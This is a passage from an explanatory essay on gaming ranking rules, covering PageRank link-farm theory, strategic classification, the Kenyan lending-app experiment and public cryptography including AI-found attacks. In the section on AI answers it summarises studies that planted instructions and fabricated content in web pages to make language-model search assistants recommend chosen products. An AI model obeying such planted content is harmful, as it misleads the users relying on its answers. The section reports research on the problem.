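In *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (2018), Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues instead consider what an attack costs. Their spammer can create pages and change their links for free, and can pay to take over any existing page outside a trusted set. For each attack, they divide the spammer's spending, as a share of the price of all untrusted pages, by the spammer's resulting share of the total score. A ranking's spam resistance is the smallest such ratio. They use the copying argument to show that any ranking that ignores the trusted set has a resistance of zero.

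If the imagined reader's jumps always go to one trusted page, the resistance is at least the probability of a jump, normally 0.15. A page that a spammer takes over can trap the reader only until the next jump, so the spammer can multiply the score of the pages it buys by at most about 6.7. To get 10% of the total score, the spammer therefore has to pay at least 1.5% of the price of all the untrusted pages.

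This guarantee holds only if spammers face a suitable set of prices. The theorem establishes that such prices exist, but the actual prices may differ. If the trusted page has few links, the pages it links to are extremely valuable to a spammer, and the search engine has to make them expensive to take over. Farach-Colton and colleagues suggest assigning a person to watch such a page and remove it from the index if a spammer seems to have acquired it.

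Trusted starting points also distort the ranking. A reader who always jumps to the same page spends at least 15% of the time there, however unimportant the page is. Farach-Colton and colleagues reduce this distortion by calculating a separate ranking from each of several trusted pages, taking every page's lowest score and rescaling the results. With k trusted pages, this can lower spam resistance by a factor of roughly 3k. They also show that the only rankings no spammer can profit from at any price are those that score only the trusted pages, which would be useless for a search engine.

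Max-flow is still used as a building block. *Anduin* (2026) proposes it for marketplaces in which software agents buy and sell services. Trust flows from a buyer to the providers it has already paid, from them to other buyers who have paid the same providers, and on to a new provider. No provider can receive more trust than the buyer has paid to providers it knows, however many fake customers the provider invents. But all providers that reach this limit tie, so the buyer cannot tell them apart.

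### Honest votes

Members can also manipulate a ranking without fake identities, by misreporting whom they trust. In the three-page web, B links to A and ranks just below it. If B links to C instead, the three pages form a circle and each scores a third. B therefore ties with A by moving its link, even if B's owner thinks as highly of A as before.

A ranking is rank-strategyproof if nobody can improve their position in this way. It is monotonic if a new incoming link never lowers a member's rank. According to Loiseau, no non-trivial ranking that is both symmetric and monotonic can be rank-strategyproof. PageRank is symmetric and monotonic, so it is not rank-strategyproof. PathRank is not symmetric, and it is both rank-strategyproof and sybilproof.

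Alon Altman and Moshe Tennenholtz, researchers at the Technion in Israel, listed several basic properties that a ranking should have and worked out which of them are compatible with giving members no reason to misreport. In general, no ranking can have all of these properties and also give members no reason to misreport.

Strategyproofness guarantees only that a member cannot gain rank by lying. A member whose rank doesn't depend on its own votes also has no reason to vote carefully.

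### The PageRank axioms

In *Ranking Systems*, Altman and Tennenholtz (2005) prove that a ranking satisfies five axioms, none of which mentions attackers, if and only if it orders pages as PageRank does. Their version of PageRank has no random jump and applies only to networks in which a reader can get from any page to any other by following links. Unlike Was and Skibski's later proof, theirs covers only the order of the pages, not their scores.

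| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Isomorphism | The names of the pages make no difference. |
| Self edge | A page that adds a link to itself moves ahead of any page it was tied with, and the order of the others stays the same. |
| Vote by committee | A page can send its votes through new pages that all link where it used to link, without changing the order of the original pages. |
| Collapsing | If two pages have the same outgoing links, and no page links to both, merging them does not change the order of the others. |
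| Proxy | If several equally ranked pages link only to one page, which links to the same number of pages, they can link to those pages directly, one each, without changing the order of the others. |

PageRank's weakness to fake identities is already present in two of the axioms. Isomorphism is the same condition as Cheng and Friedman's symmetry. The self-edge axiom comes close to describing an attack. For cases where pages cannot link to themselves, a footnote replaces the self-link with a link to one new page, which links only back to the original. This is the exchange of links with a partner page that multiplies a PageRank score by three or four.

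Without the random jump, the gain has no upper limit. A page with one outgoing link doubles its score relative to all the others by adding one such partner. With 99 partners, its score is 100 times as high, and the other original pages stay in the same order.

Altman and Tennenholtz do not present any of this as a danger. They call the self-edge axiom "quite intuitive", and it is, if page owners sincerely link to the pages they think matter. They wanted to isolate the essence of PageRank so that people could compare it with other rankings, which did not require them to consider an attacker.

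A complete set of axioms determines the order a rule produces for any given network. Finding out whether someone can profit by changing the network also requires specifying who can change which links, at what cost and for what gain. Resistance to fake identities could be added as an axiom, but it would contradict the isomorphism axiom for every non-trivial ranking that also has to work on disconnected networks such as the web. Someone who tried to add it would immediately discover this problem. Someone working with only the five axioms would not, because PageRank satisfies all of them and they are therefore consistent.

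### Hitting time

Hopcroft and Sheldon looked for a score that keeps most of PageRank but ignores a page's own links. They used the probability, p, that a reader who starts on a random page reaches the page being scored before making a random jump. A related quantity, which they call the page's hitting time, is the average number of steps to reach it.

From their theorem, a page's PageRank is:

PageRank = 0.15 × p / q

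Here q is the probability that a reader who leaves the page jumps before coming back to it. A page's own links can change q but not p, because the reader can follow those links only after reaching the page. For most pages q is close to one. If a page and a partner link only to each other, the reader comes back within two steps unless a jump intervenes, so q drops to 1 − 0.85², or 0.2775, which accounts for the factor of 3.6. Hopcroft and Sheldon remove this gain by dropping q and ranking pages by p alone.

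A page can still harm others by withdrawing its links, but this only takes away what it contributed. Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that a page that changes only its own links cannot overtake a page with at least twice its reputation, and can catch up with at most 13 pages whose reputation is at least 50% higher than its own.

Fake pages remain useful because random jumps land on them. Suppose again that 1,000 boosting pages link to a target with no outside links. The reader starts on the target with probability 1/N and on a boosting page with probability 1,000/N, and follows the link to the target 85% of the time. The target's p is therefore 851/N, compared with 1/N for a page nobody links to. The farm multiplies the target's reputation by 851 under hitting time and by about 3,000 under PageRank, so hitting time removes only the factor of 3.6.

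Hopcroft and Sheldon acknowledge that an attacker with enough fake pages could raise its reputation almost to 0.85 and drive everyone else's to zero. They argue that on the web this would take a very large number of pages, but that is weak protection because a program can make pages so easily. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* notes that spammers can avoid hosting costs by using free blog services. The better remedy, which Hopcroft and Sheldon also mention, is to let the reader start only on trusted pages, as TrustRank does.

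Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016), in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, worked out the best attack on each of the four combinations. Every one also involves dropping the attacker's links to honest members.

| Ranking | Where the reader starts | Best use of fake identities |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Any page | As many as possible, with links in both directions |
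| Personalised PageRank | One chosen page | Just one, with links in both directions |
| Hitting time | Any page | As many as possible, each linking to the attacker |
| Personalised hitting time | One chosen page | None |

They then simulated networks of 500 members, each of whom had dealt with 50 others. Under personalised PageRank, a single fake identity raised an attacker by roughly 70 places on average. The two rankings whose random walks can start at any member were less resistant, while under personalised hitting time the attacker's rank barely changed.

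Because a ranking that resists manipulation is of little use if it cannot identify good members, Liu and colleagues measured how often honest members' dealings succeeded when they chose the highest-scoring partner from a random 5% of members. In networks of 100 members where each attacker had ten fake identities, personalised hitting time gave the best results when attackers made up more than 4% of members in sparse networks, or more than 10% in dense ones. With fewer attackers, PageRank and ordinary hitting time were slightly better in sparse networks, and a simple average of members' reports was best in dense ones. The networks were artificial, and their trustworthy members were also better judges of others, which favours any ranking that passes trust along.

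### Links that look sincere

The theorem about personalised hitting time assumes that no honest member endorses a fake identity. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that getting an endorsement for a fake should be about as hard as getting one for oneself, and no more useful. That is reasonable, but it does not cover the case where the attacker buys endorsements for itself. Cheng and Friedman's definition also excludes such purchases, since the attacker's group cannot receive more trust from outside than the attacker already had.

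No ranking that uses only the link graph can discount bought links without also discounting sincere ones, because the two look the same in the graph. J.C. Penney's 2,015 links would have counted under any of these rules if the pages they came from had any reputation to pass on.

Some protections against fake identities make bought links more attractive. Under PathRank, a single link from a page next to the starting point puts the buyer two steps away, ahead of more distant pages that thousands of others recommend. Under hitting time, a page's own links cannot change its reputation, so a seller loses no reputation by adding one, whereas under PageRank the seller might lose a little.

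The theorems can limit what an attacker gains by buying links. Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that no page can contribute more to another page's reputation than it has itself. In *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, Tran, Min and colleagues (2009) describe a voting system that limits an attacker's bogus votes to about the number of links from honest users to the attacker's identities. Ten thousand fake accounts with three such links in total get about three votes, but an attacker who buys another hundred links can cast about a hundred more.

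Farach-Colton and colleagues come closest to covering the trade in links, because their analysis includes a spammer who can pay. They model the purchase of whole pages instead of single links, and say this makes no difference for the rankings they study. But the prices are an input to their theorem, which cannot raise the price that the owner of a private blog network charges for a link.

Methods for detecting fake accounts in social networks have a similar limit. They generally rely on honest members forming one well-connected region with few links to the fakes. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* reports that Schoenebeck and colleagues found a way to defeat such methods by attacking the edge of the network. It also describes "pseudonym parties", which people attend in person to prove that each of them is a single human being. These could stop one person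 from posing as a thousand, but anyone who attended could still sell a link.

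## Hidden rules that were gamed as well

Spammers may have gamed PageRank mainly because they could read the formula. If so, hidden rules should be much harder to game.

### AI answers built from web pages

AI assistants that search the web are one test of this, because nobody can write down the rule they use to choose what to recommend. According to *GEOHunter* (2026), the assistant first retrieves web pages, and a language model then uses them to write one answer with a list of references. A company that wants a mention needs the assistant to retrieve its page and the model to favour it. The model's preferences come from training, so even its engineers could not publish them as a formula.

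Marketers call attempts to influence AI answers generative engine optimisation. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) summarises an early study by Aggarwal and colleagues, which found that rewriting a page could raise its visibility in these answers by up to 40%. The gains were particularly large for sites that ranked low. Rewriting isn't always gaming, since a clearer page may deserve more attention.

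Other experiments tested outright manipulation. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, gives most weight to a 2025 study by Nestaas and colleagues, who wrote web content designed to make language models prefer a particular product. On commercial systems, this raised the share of answers recommending a nonexistent camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. It also made models choose some plugins, or add-on tools, up to 7.2 times as often. In an earlier test on a model from the AI search company Perplexity, Pfrommer and colleagues planted instructions in a document and raised their target by about three ranks.

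According to the survey, some of these experiments skip the retrieval step. Pfrommer and colleagues gave the system the addresses of the pages to read. In a 2026 study, Jin and colleagues often got models from four families to rank their target product first, but they gave each model a fixed list of ten products. Such results show that a page can sway a model that reads it, but not that an assistant would find the page. The companies have also changed their products since the 2025 study.

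Two demonstrations covered the whole process. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published an article on a personal website with little traffic about the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists, based on a supposed contest in South Dakota. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain confirms that this was enough to fool ChatGPT. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports on researchers who wrote about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

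An assistant can also pick up false information that nobody aimed at it. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes checking a story about a multinational oil storage company and finding AI search answers that drew on a real company's fictional website. The phone numbers listed online for the oil company also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston and a taxi service near Dallas.

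On well-covered subjects, assistants have done better. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that every chatbot caught the falsehood. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and were less likely than the search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

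These results are compatible if manipulation works best when an assistant has few other sources to draw on. No other page discussed the invented concept or ranked journalists by hot dogs eaten, whereas many news organisations had covered the shelling of the monastery. Google bombs had worked for the same reason. But the propaganda test measured how systems handle false stories already in circulation, not how they would respond to a campaign designed to influence them.

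Older methods seem to be much less effective against AI search. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that AI search systems filter out traditional search spam when they retrieve pages, while content aimed at the language model still works. Ordinary and AI search also use largely different sources. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews and its Gemini model. On average, less than a fifth of the sources that any two of them used for a query appeared in both. Ordinary search drew more on popular, government and university sites.

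Vendors now offer to influence AI answers, much as others sell links to influence Google rankings. *GEOHunter* traces a network in China, where more than 700 million people had used generative AI by mid-2026. Clients pay a vendor, and accounts in the vendor's network publish promotional material on platforms that AI assistants read. Having paying clients doesn't prove that the service works, since people have also bought links that did nothing for their Google rankings.

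People can manipulate a system without knowing its rule, as long as they can supply some of its inputs and see its outputs. Adam Mathes discovered the Google bomb this way. We can't tell from these cases whether publishing the rule would have made matters worse, because no assistant has an otherwise identical version with a public rule to compare it with.

### A model of gaming

Economists and computer scientists study this question as strategic classification. In their models, someone sets a scoring rule, and the people it scores then change their behaviour to get a better result. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) uses a version simple enough to work through by hand.

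Suppose a programme is meant to pay Amina $40 a week and Brian $48, but can observe only how many phone calls they make. Normally Amina makes 20 calls and Brian 24, so a rate of $2 per call gives the right payments. Once they know the rate, both will make extra calls until the effort of one more equals what it earns. In the model, d extra calls take effort worth cd²/2 dollars, where c is higher for people who find gaming harder. The best number of extra calls is the rate divided by c. If c is 0.25 for Amina and 1 for Brian, Amina makes 2/0.25 = 8 extra calls and Brian makes 2. Amina now makes 28 calls and Brian 26, so the rule pays her more than him, when it should pay her less.

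The programme can keep its average payment at $44 by raising or lowering everyone's payment by the same fixed amount, which doesn't change anyone's incentive to make calls. The table shows what happens at different rates.

| Rate per call | Fixed amount | Amina's calls | Brian's calls | Amina's payment | Brian's payment | Error for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2, if nobody games | $0 | 20 | 24 | $40 | $48 | $0 |
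| $2 | −$10 | 28 | 26 | $46 | $42 | $6 |
| $1 | $19.50 | 24 | 25 | $43.50 | $44.50 | $3.50 |
| $0 | $44 | 20 | 24 | $44 | $44 | $4 |

At $2 per call, the programme would do better to ignore the calls and pay everyone $44. The best rate is about 67 cents per call, which leaves an error of $3.33 per person. A rule that allows for gaming therefore gives less weight to behaviour that is easy to fake, but can't recover all the information that gaming destroys.

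The errors arise because Amina and Brian differ in how easily they can game the rule. If c were 0.25 for both, each would make 8 extra calls, and the programme could correct the payments by subtracting $16 from both. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) note in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their paper, that people may still waste a lot of effort in that case. Gaming can even make a rule more accurate if the people who should score highly find it easiest to game. On the web, the opposite is more likely, because the owner of a good site may never think of building a link farm.

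If Amina and Brian don't know that calls count, they have no reason to make more, and the $2 rule stays exactly right. So secrecy, while it lasts, helps a rule that makes no allowance for gaming.

Secrecy can make a rule less accurate even when the rule allows for gaming. Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose natural score is at least 50, and knows that applicants will raise their scores by up to 10 points if that secures a loan. The lender announces a pass mark of 60. Everyone with a natural score of at least 50 reaches it and no one else does, so the lender makes no mistakes. If the lender hides the mark and applicants guess that it is 55, those between 50 and 55 raise their scores only to 55, and those between 55 and 60 make no effort. The lender then rejects every applicant between 50 and 60, all of whom it wanted to accept.

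*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error that comes from hiding a rule designed to withstand gaming instead of publishing it. The paper proves that this price is positive under certain conditions, so whoever sets the rule would then do better to publish it. It also notes that people try to learn and game hidden rules, such as those behind credit scores.

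Some groups can learn more about a hidden rule than others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes research in which people learn about such a rule from the scores of others like themselves. A group that sees fewer examples is worse at working out what the rule rewards, so the results can be unfair even if the same rule applies to everyone.

### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested the theory in Nairobi with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics. They gave 1,557 participants a smartphone app they had built to imitate the lending apps common in Kenya, which base the size of a loan on how people use their phones. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of each person's phone use, such as the number of calls and texts.

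The first part of the experiment measured how hard each kind of behaviour was to fake. In some weeks, the app gave participants no reason to change their behaviour, and in others it paid them to do more or less of one thing, for instance 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability also found gaming about twice as easy as those at the 10th.

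The second part offered rewards of up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if the app guessed that the user had a certain trait, such as a high income. Björkegren and colleagues compared a standard statistical rule, which assumed that behaviour would not change, with a robust rule that allowed for gaming. Each rule used at most three features. For income, the standard rule added 0.625 cents per outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents per outgoing text. The robust rule cut the weight on calls by 13% and the weight on texts by 73%, because texts are so easy to manipulate.

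Some participants learned only which trait the app was meant to detect. Others also saw the rule in plain language, with a calculator that showed what they would earn for different behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues' 2026 appendix gives an example rule that pays 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent and another 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

The table shows the typical gap between what each rule paid people and what it should have paid them, averaged over all the traits with extra weight on large errors.

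| Rule | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Switching from the hidden standard rule to the disclosed robust rule raised the error by only 9.3%, though sampling error means the true increase could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The robust design therefore avoided an estimated 59% of the increase caused by disclosure. For the income rule alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was too small to distinguish from chance.

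Secrecy worked here because people guessed badly. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded when they did not know it, compared with 75.4% when they did. For example, people with high incomes sent fewer texts, but participants who tried to look rich without seeing the rule tended to send more. Even the robust rule did better when it was hidden. The price of opacity was therefore negative in this experiment, although the theory allows it to be positive.

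This is good evidence that publishing a rule can increase gaming, and that better design can prevent much of the damage. It is weaker evidence about rules that stay in use for years. To keep the rule secret, Björkegren and colleagues never gave participants the hidden version of a rule after showing them the disclosed one for the same trait. The payments of a few dollars a week were also too small to support an industry like the one that sells links. The phone data predicted people's traits so weakly to begin with that the errors were about as large as the average payment.

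The robust design also depends on good estimates of what gaming costs. Björkegren and colleagues measured these costs by paying people to game the app for weeks. When they instead asked 171 people to estimate the costs, the answers correlated only 0.30 with the measured values. Their model's prediction of the disclosed robust rule's error, $4.02, was accurate, but its prediction for the standard rule, $7.78, was far above the actual $4.64.

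Companies more often keep a rule secret and retrain it as people adapt. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, the retrained rule came close to the robust rule's accuracy after about four rounds, then became less accurate. The rule for predicting intelligence eventually did worse than it had before any retraining.

In these terms, PageRank was a standard rule, because its equation gives weight to a link regardless of how hard the link was to obtain. TrustRank is closer to a robust one, because it shifts weight to links that are harder to obtain. Both formulas are public, but they have different weaknesses.

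### Rules that get out

The best evidence outside the laboratory that secrecy helps comes from a government programme in Colombia, where local officials learned the rule that decided who was eligible for benefits. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Camacho and Conover, which found the manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget.

Other cases show how much people can infer about a rule they have never seen. When a census in Indonesia included a question about flat-screen televisions, people became 16% less likely to report owning one in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. In Chile, stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish helped vendors learn how inspectors worked and get around them. A search for the phrase "hack your credit score" found more than 50,000 websites, though many may have offered useless advice.

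Some search engine secrets have leaked too. In January 2023, source code from the Russian search company Yandex appeared online, including a long list of factors it used to rank pages. In May 2024, internal documents describing thousands of attributes in Google's search systems became public. These leaks only partly test whether secrecy prevents manipulation. The Google documents did not give the attributes' weights, so a spammer could learn what Google stored about a page but not how much each item mattered. A company can also change its ranking rule after a leak.

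Neither leak by itself shows that secrecy had been holding spammers back. To test that, researchers would have to measure spam the same way before and after each leak, and separate its effect from that of other changes. This is especially difficult for the Google leak, because the documents came out about two months after Google introduced new spam policies in March 2024.

### How much to disclose, and to whom

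The risk of gaming is only one consideration in deciding whether to make a rule public, since the people it affects may want to know whether it treats them fairly. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) starts from full disclosure to everyone and asks which objections justify withholding information.

De Laat sees little danger in publishing simple rankings based on users' votes, such as hotel or restaurant rankings. If hotel owners learn that guests' ratings of cleanliness count, they will clean the rooms. They may also buy favourable reviews, which de Laat treats as a separate problem for the website to control. The history of PageRank suggests that the two problems are hard to separate, since many site owners found it easier to make or buy links than to improve their pages.

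De Laat thinks rules that predict behaviour from indirect signs are more vulnerable. A tax authority might look for unusually large donations to charity, and a tax evader who knew this could stop donating. De Laat therefore recommends that only oversight bodies see the whole rule and the data behind it, while people affected by a decision get an explanation of that decision. American law already requires credit bureaus to give a similar explanation to people who ask, listing the key factors that lowered their score.

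The argument depends on how easily people can game the rule, as de Laat acknowledges by limiting it to signs that are not yet robust against manipulation. The Kenyan experiment later showed that a rule can be made much more robust, though not completely. An organisation that can accept an accuracy loss of around 9% has less reason to keep its rule secret. Limited disclosure is easier to defend where even a small loss would be dangerous, as in airport security.

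The main objection to secrecy is that it also keeps out people who might find faults. Outsiders can test a hidden system by trying different inputs, but de Laat concedes that this takes a lot of work and reveals only a limited amount. An oversight body can look inside, but the public has to rely on its competence and independence. The body may also miss problems that a larger and more varied group of critics would notice.

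Outsiders can investigate manipulation of a secret rule more easily if its inputs are public. Doug Pierce could trace the links to J.C. Penney because they were on the open web. Auditors can count the sources an AI assistant cites, but *GEOHunter* notes that this does not tell them who produced the content. To find out whether a company paid for a recommendation, they have to trace the accounts that published the content.

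## Encryption algorithms that are public and mostly hold

Cryptographers had to choose between hiding and publishing their methods long before search companies did. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. One of them, which cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short piece of information that only the sender and receiver hold.

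The reasons were practical. An army can't keep a method secret for long when thousands of people use it, and replacing the method means retraining them all, whereas the army can change a key overnight. A designer who follows the principle loses little by publishing a cipher, and strangers may find flaws the designer missed, but the principle doesn't require publication.

### The contest that produced AES

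The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects much of the world's internet traffic and stored data. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers from any country to propose a replacement for its 1970s standard, whose keys were so short that computers could by then find them by trying every possibility. NIST published 15 designs in full in 1998. For two years, other cryptographers tried to break them, as did the contestants, who stood to gain by finding flaws in rival designs. NIST thought all five finalists were secure enough, so it also considered speed and simplicity when it chose a design by two Belgian cryptographers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in 2000. The design became the standard in 2001.

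The shortest AES key has 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys. A billion computers that each tested a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all. Cryptographers count any faster method as a break, even one too slow to use. By that standard AES was broken in 2011, when Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found an attack about four times as fast as trying every key.

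Researchers also attack weakened versions of ciphers to see how much safety margin is left. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack assumes that the attacker can have any message encrypted under the unknown key and see the result. It needs 2¹⁰⁵ such messages, which makes it completely impractical, and it does not work on the full ten-round cipher.

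### What a security proof says

AES requires both sides to have the same key already. Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate secretly, because the receiver publishes one key for encrypting and keeps another private for decrypting. For many public-key schemes, cryptographers have proved that anyone who could break the scheme could use the break to solve a specific mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Each proof defines what the attacker can do and what counts as a break.

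A scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979 is a simple example. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product, N. To send a number, the sender squares it and transmits the remainder after division by N. Decrypting means finding a square root of that remainder, which is easy for someone who knows the primes.

Suppose N is 77 and someone has a machine that decrypts without knowing the primes. They square 9 to get 81, divide by 77, and give the machine the remainder, 4. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 2, 9, 68 and 75. The machine receives the same input whichever of them was the starting number, so half the time it will return 2 or 75. If it returns 2, then 9² − 2² = 77 = (9 − 2) × (9 + 2) = 7 × 11. Those are the secret primes, and 75 leads to them almost as easily. The method works for an N of any size. A machine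 that can decrypt can therefore also split N into its primes, and nobody has published a fast way to do that for large numbers on an ordinary computer.

The same steps become an attack if the attacker can persuade the receiver to decrypt a chosen number. The attacker submits the 4, gets back 2 and uses it to find the primes. The proof remains correct, but it covers only attackers who cannot request decryptions.

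The definition of a break matters just as much. In the early 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a stricter definition, in which the attacker picks two messages, receives the encryption of one, and breaks the scheme by guessing which one noticeably more than half the time. Rabin's basic scheme fails this test because an attacker can square both messages and compare the results with the encryption. Many later schemes pass it, provided the mathematical problem they rely on is hard.

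AES has no proof of this kind. Its designers proved that it resists two well-known families of attack. Users trust it against other attacks because everyone who has tried to break it has failed.

### What PageRank lacks

A spammer can use the link farm theorems to calculate exactly how much score each extra boosting page will add. An eavesdropper can't learn anything comparable from the full description of AES, because the output also depends on a key the eavesdropper doesn't have. PageRank has no key, and its inputs are links on the public web. It also has no setting that makes attacks much harder with little drawback. Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of trying every key, whereas lowering the damping factor from 0.85 to 0.5 still leaves the best farm's target with almost three-quarters of its score.

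Cryptographers can also agree on whether an attack has succeeded. PageRank's equation holds even on a web full of link farms, so someone has to judge why a page's owner made a link before calling it manipulation. The theorems on fake identities define a successful attack precisely, but their definitions don't distinguish bought links from sincere ones.

A cipher also works regardless of anyone's honesty. It encrypts false messages as reliably as true ones, and cryptographers routinely test ciphers against attackers who choose every message to be encrypted. PageRank's scores, by contrast, are useful only if people link to pages they value.

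Encryption succeeds partly because its task is narrow. AES can keep a message from people without the key, but it can't stop the recipient from leaking it. Criminals also use AES to lock victims' files and demand a ransom, which works because the cipher is strong. Programmers can also make mistakes that let attackers in without breaking the algorithm. Anthropic reports that its model found such errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data.

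### SIKE and HAWK

In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke SIKE, a public-key scheme. Running on one core of an ordinary processor, their program recovered the secret key for the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour and for the largest in under a day.

SIKE was a candidate in another NIST contest, this time for post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Its underlying method had been public since 2011, and it had survived three rounds of the contest. It also had a security proof, based on the problem of finding a hidden map between two elliptic curves, which many encryption schemes use. SIKE published where the map sent certain points, because the two sides needed this to arrive at the same key. Castryck and Decru showed that those points made the map easy to find, using a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The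 security proof was valid, but it had assumed that finding the map was hard.

A less serious break came in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview improved on the best known attack against HAWK, a post-quantum scheme for digital signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Earlier work had proved that HAWK would be easier to attack if an attacker could find a certain kind of hidden symmetry, but not whether this was possible. The model found one, which according to Anthropic cut the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK's keys would have to double in size to restore the intended security, which removes much of its appeal.

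Both schemes were completely public, and mathematicians already had a theorem that pointed towards each attack. Reviewers could know every step of the algorithm and still not see how the theorem applied to it.

### The findings of late 2026

AI models have since produced two more sets of findings: a published attack on lattice cryptography and a group of undisclosed weaknesses in algorithms that people use now. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) warns that people are confusing the two.

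Anthropic published the lattice results on 30 November. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and finding the grid point nearest to a given spot can be very hard in hundreds of dimensions. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes them more efficient. Anthropic's main algorithm exploits this pattern on a quantum computer, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who saw the results two weeks early.

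Anthropic's attack is quasi-polynomial, so the number of steps it takes grows unusually slowly as the lattice's structured components get bigger. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, where n is the size of a component, going from 256 to 512 multiplies the number of steps by 2²⁵⁶. The same change multiplies it by only about 131,000 in a simple case of quasi-polynomial growth, where the number of steps is n to the power log₂ n.

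But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions this way, so the older attacks still need much less computation. It expects the new attack to improve, and thinks the open question is whether any improvement will reduce the computation needed to break real systems. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for using them. After assessing Anthropic's reported research, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic, however, said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

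The existence of the undisclosed weaknesses became public on 2 December, when US agencies said AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agrees that these discoveries are separate from those in the lattice papers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse,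 called the discovery affecting current algorithms new and valid.

| | Lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they concern | Structured lattices, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Unnamed algorithms in current use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| What outsiders can check | The published mathematics | Almost nothing |
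| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Yes | The companies have not said |
| Official view of the danger | NIST remains confident in its standards | US and British agencies see no immediate threat, but the US wants a faster switch to post-quantum algorithms |

Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms the companies mean. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, examined guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. The guidance tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than two of the larger ones, but accepts one of those two and RSA, an older public-key method, as temporary measures. Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure many web connections, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not say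 that anyone has weakened the listed algorithms, and that none of them were approved for US national security systems. NIST's stated confidence doesn't help here because, as Soghoian notes, it appears to concern only the lattice work.

### Understanding or survival

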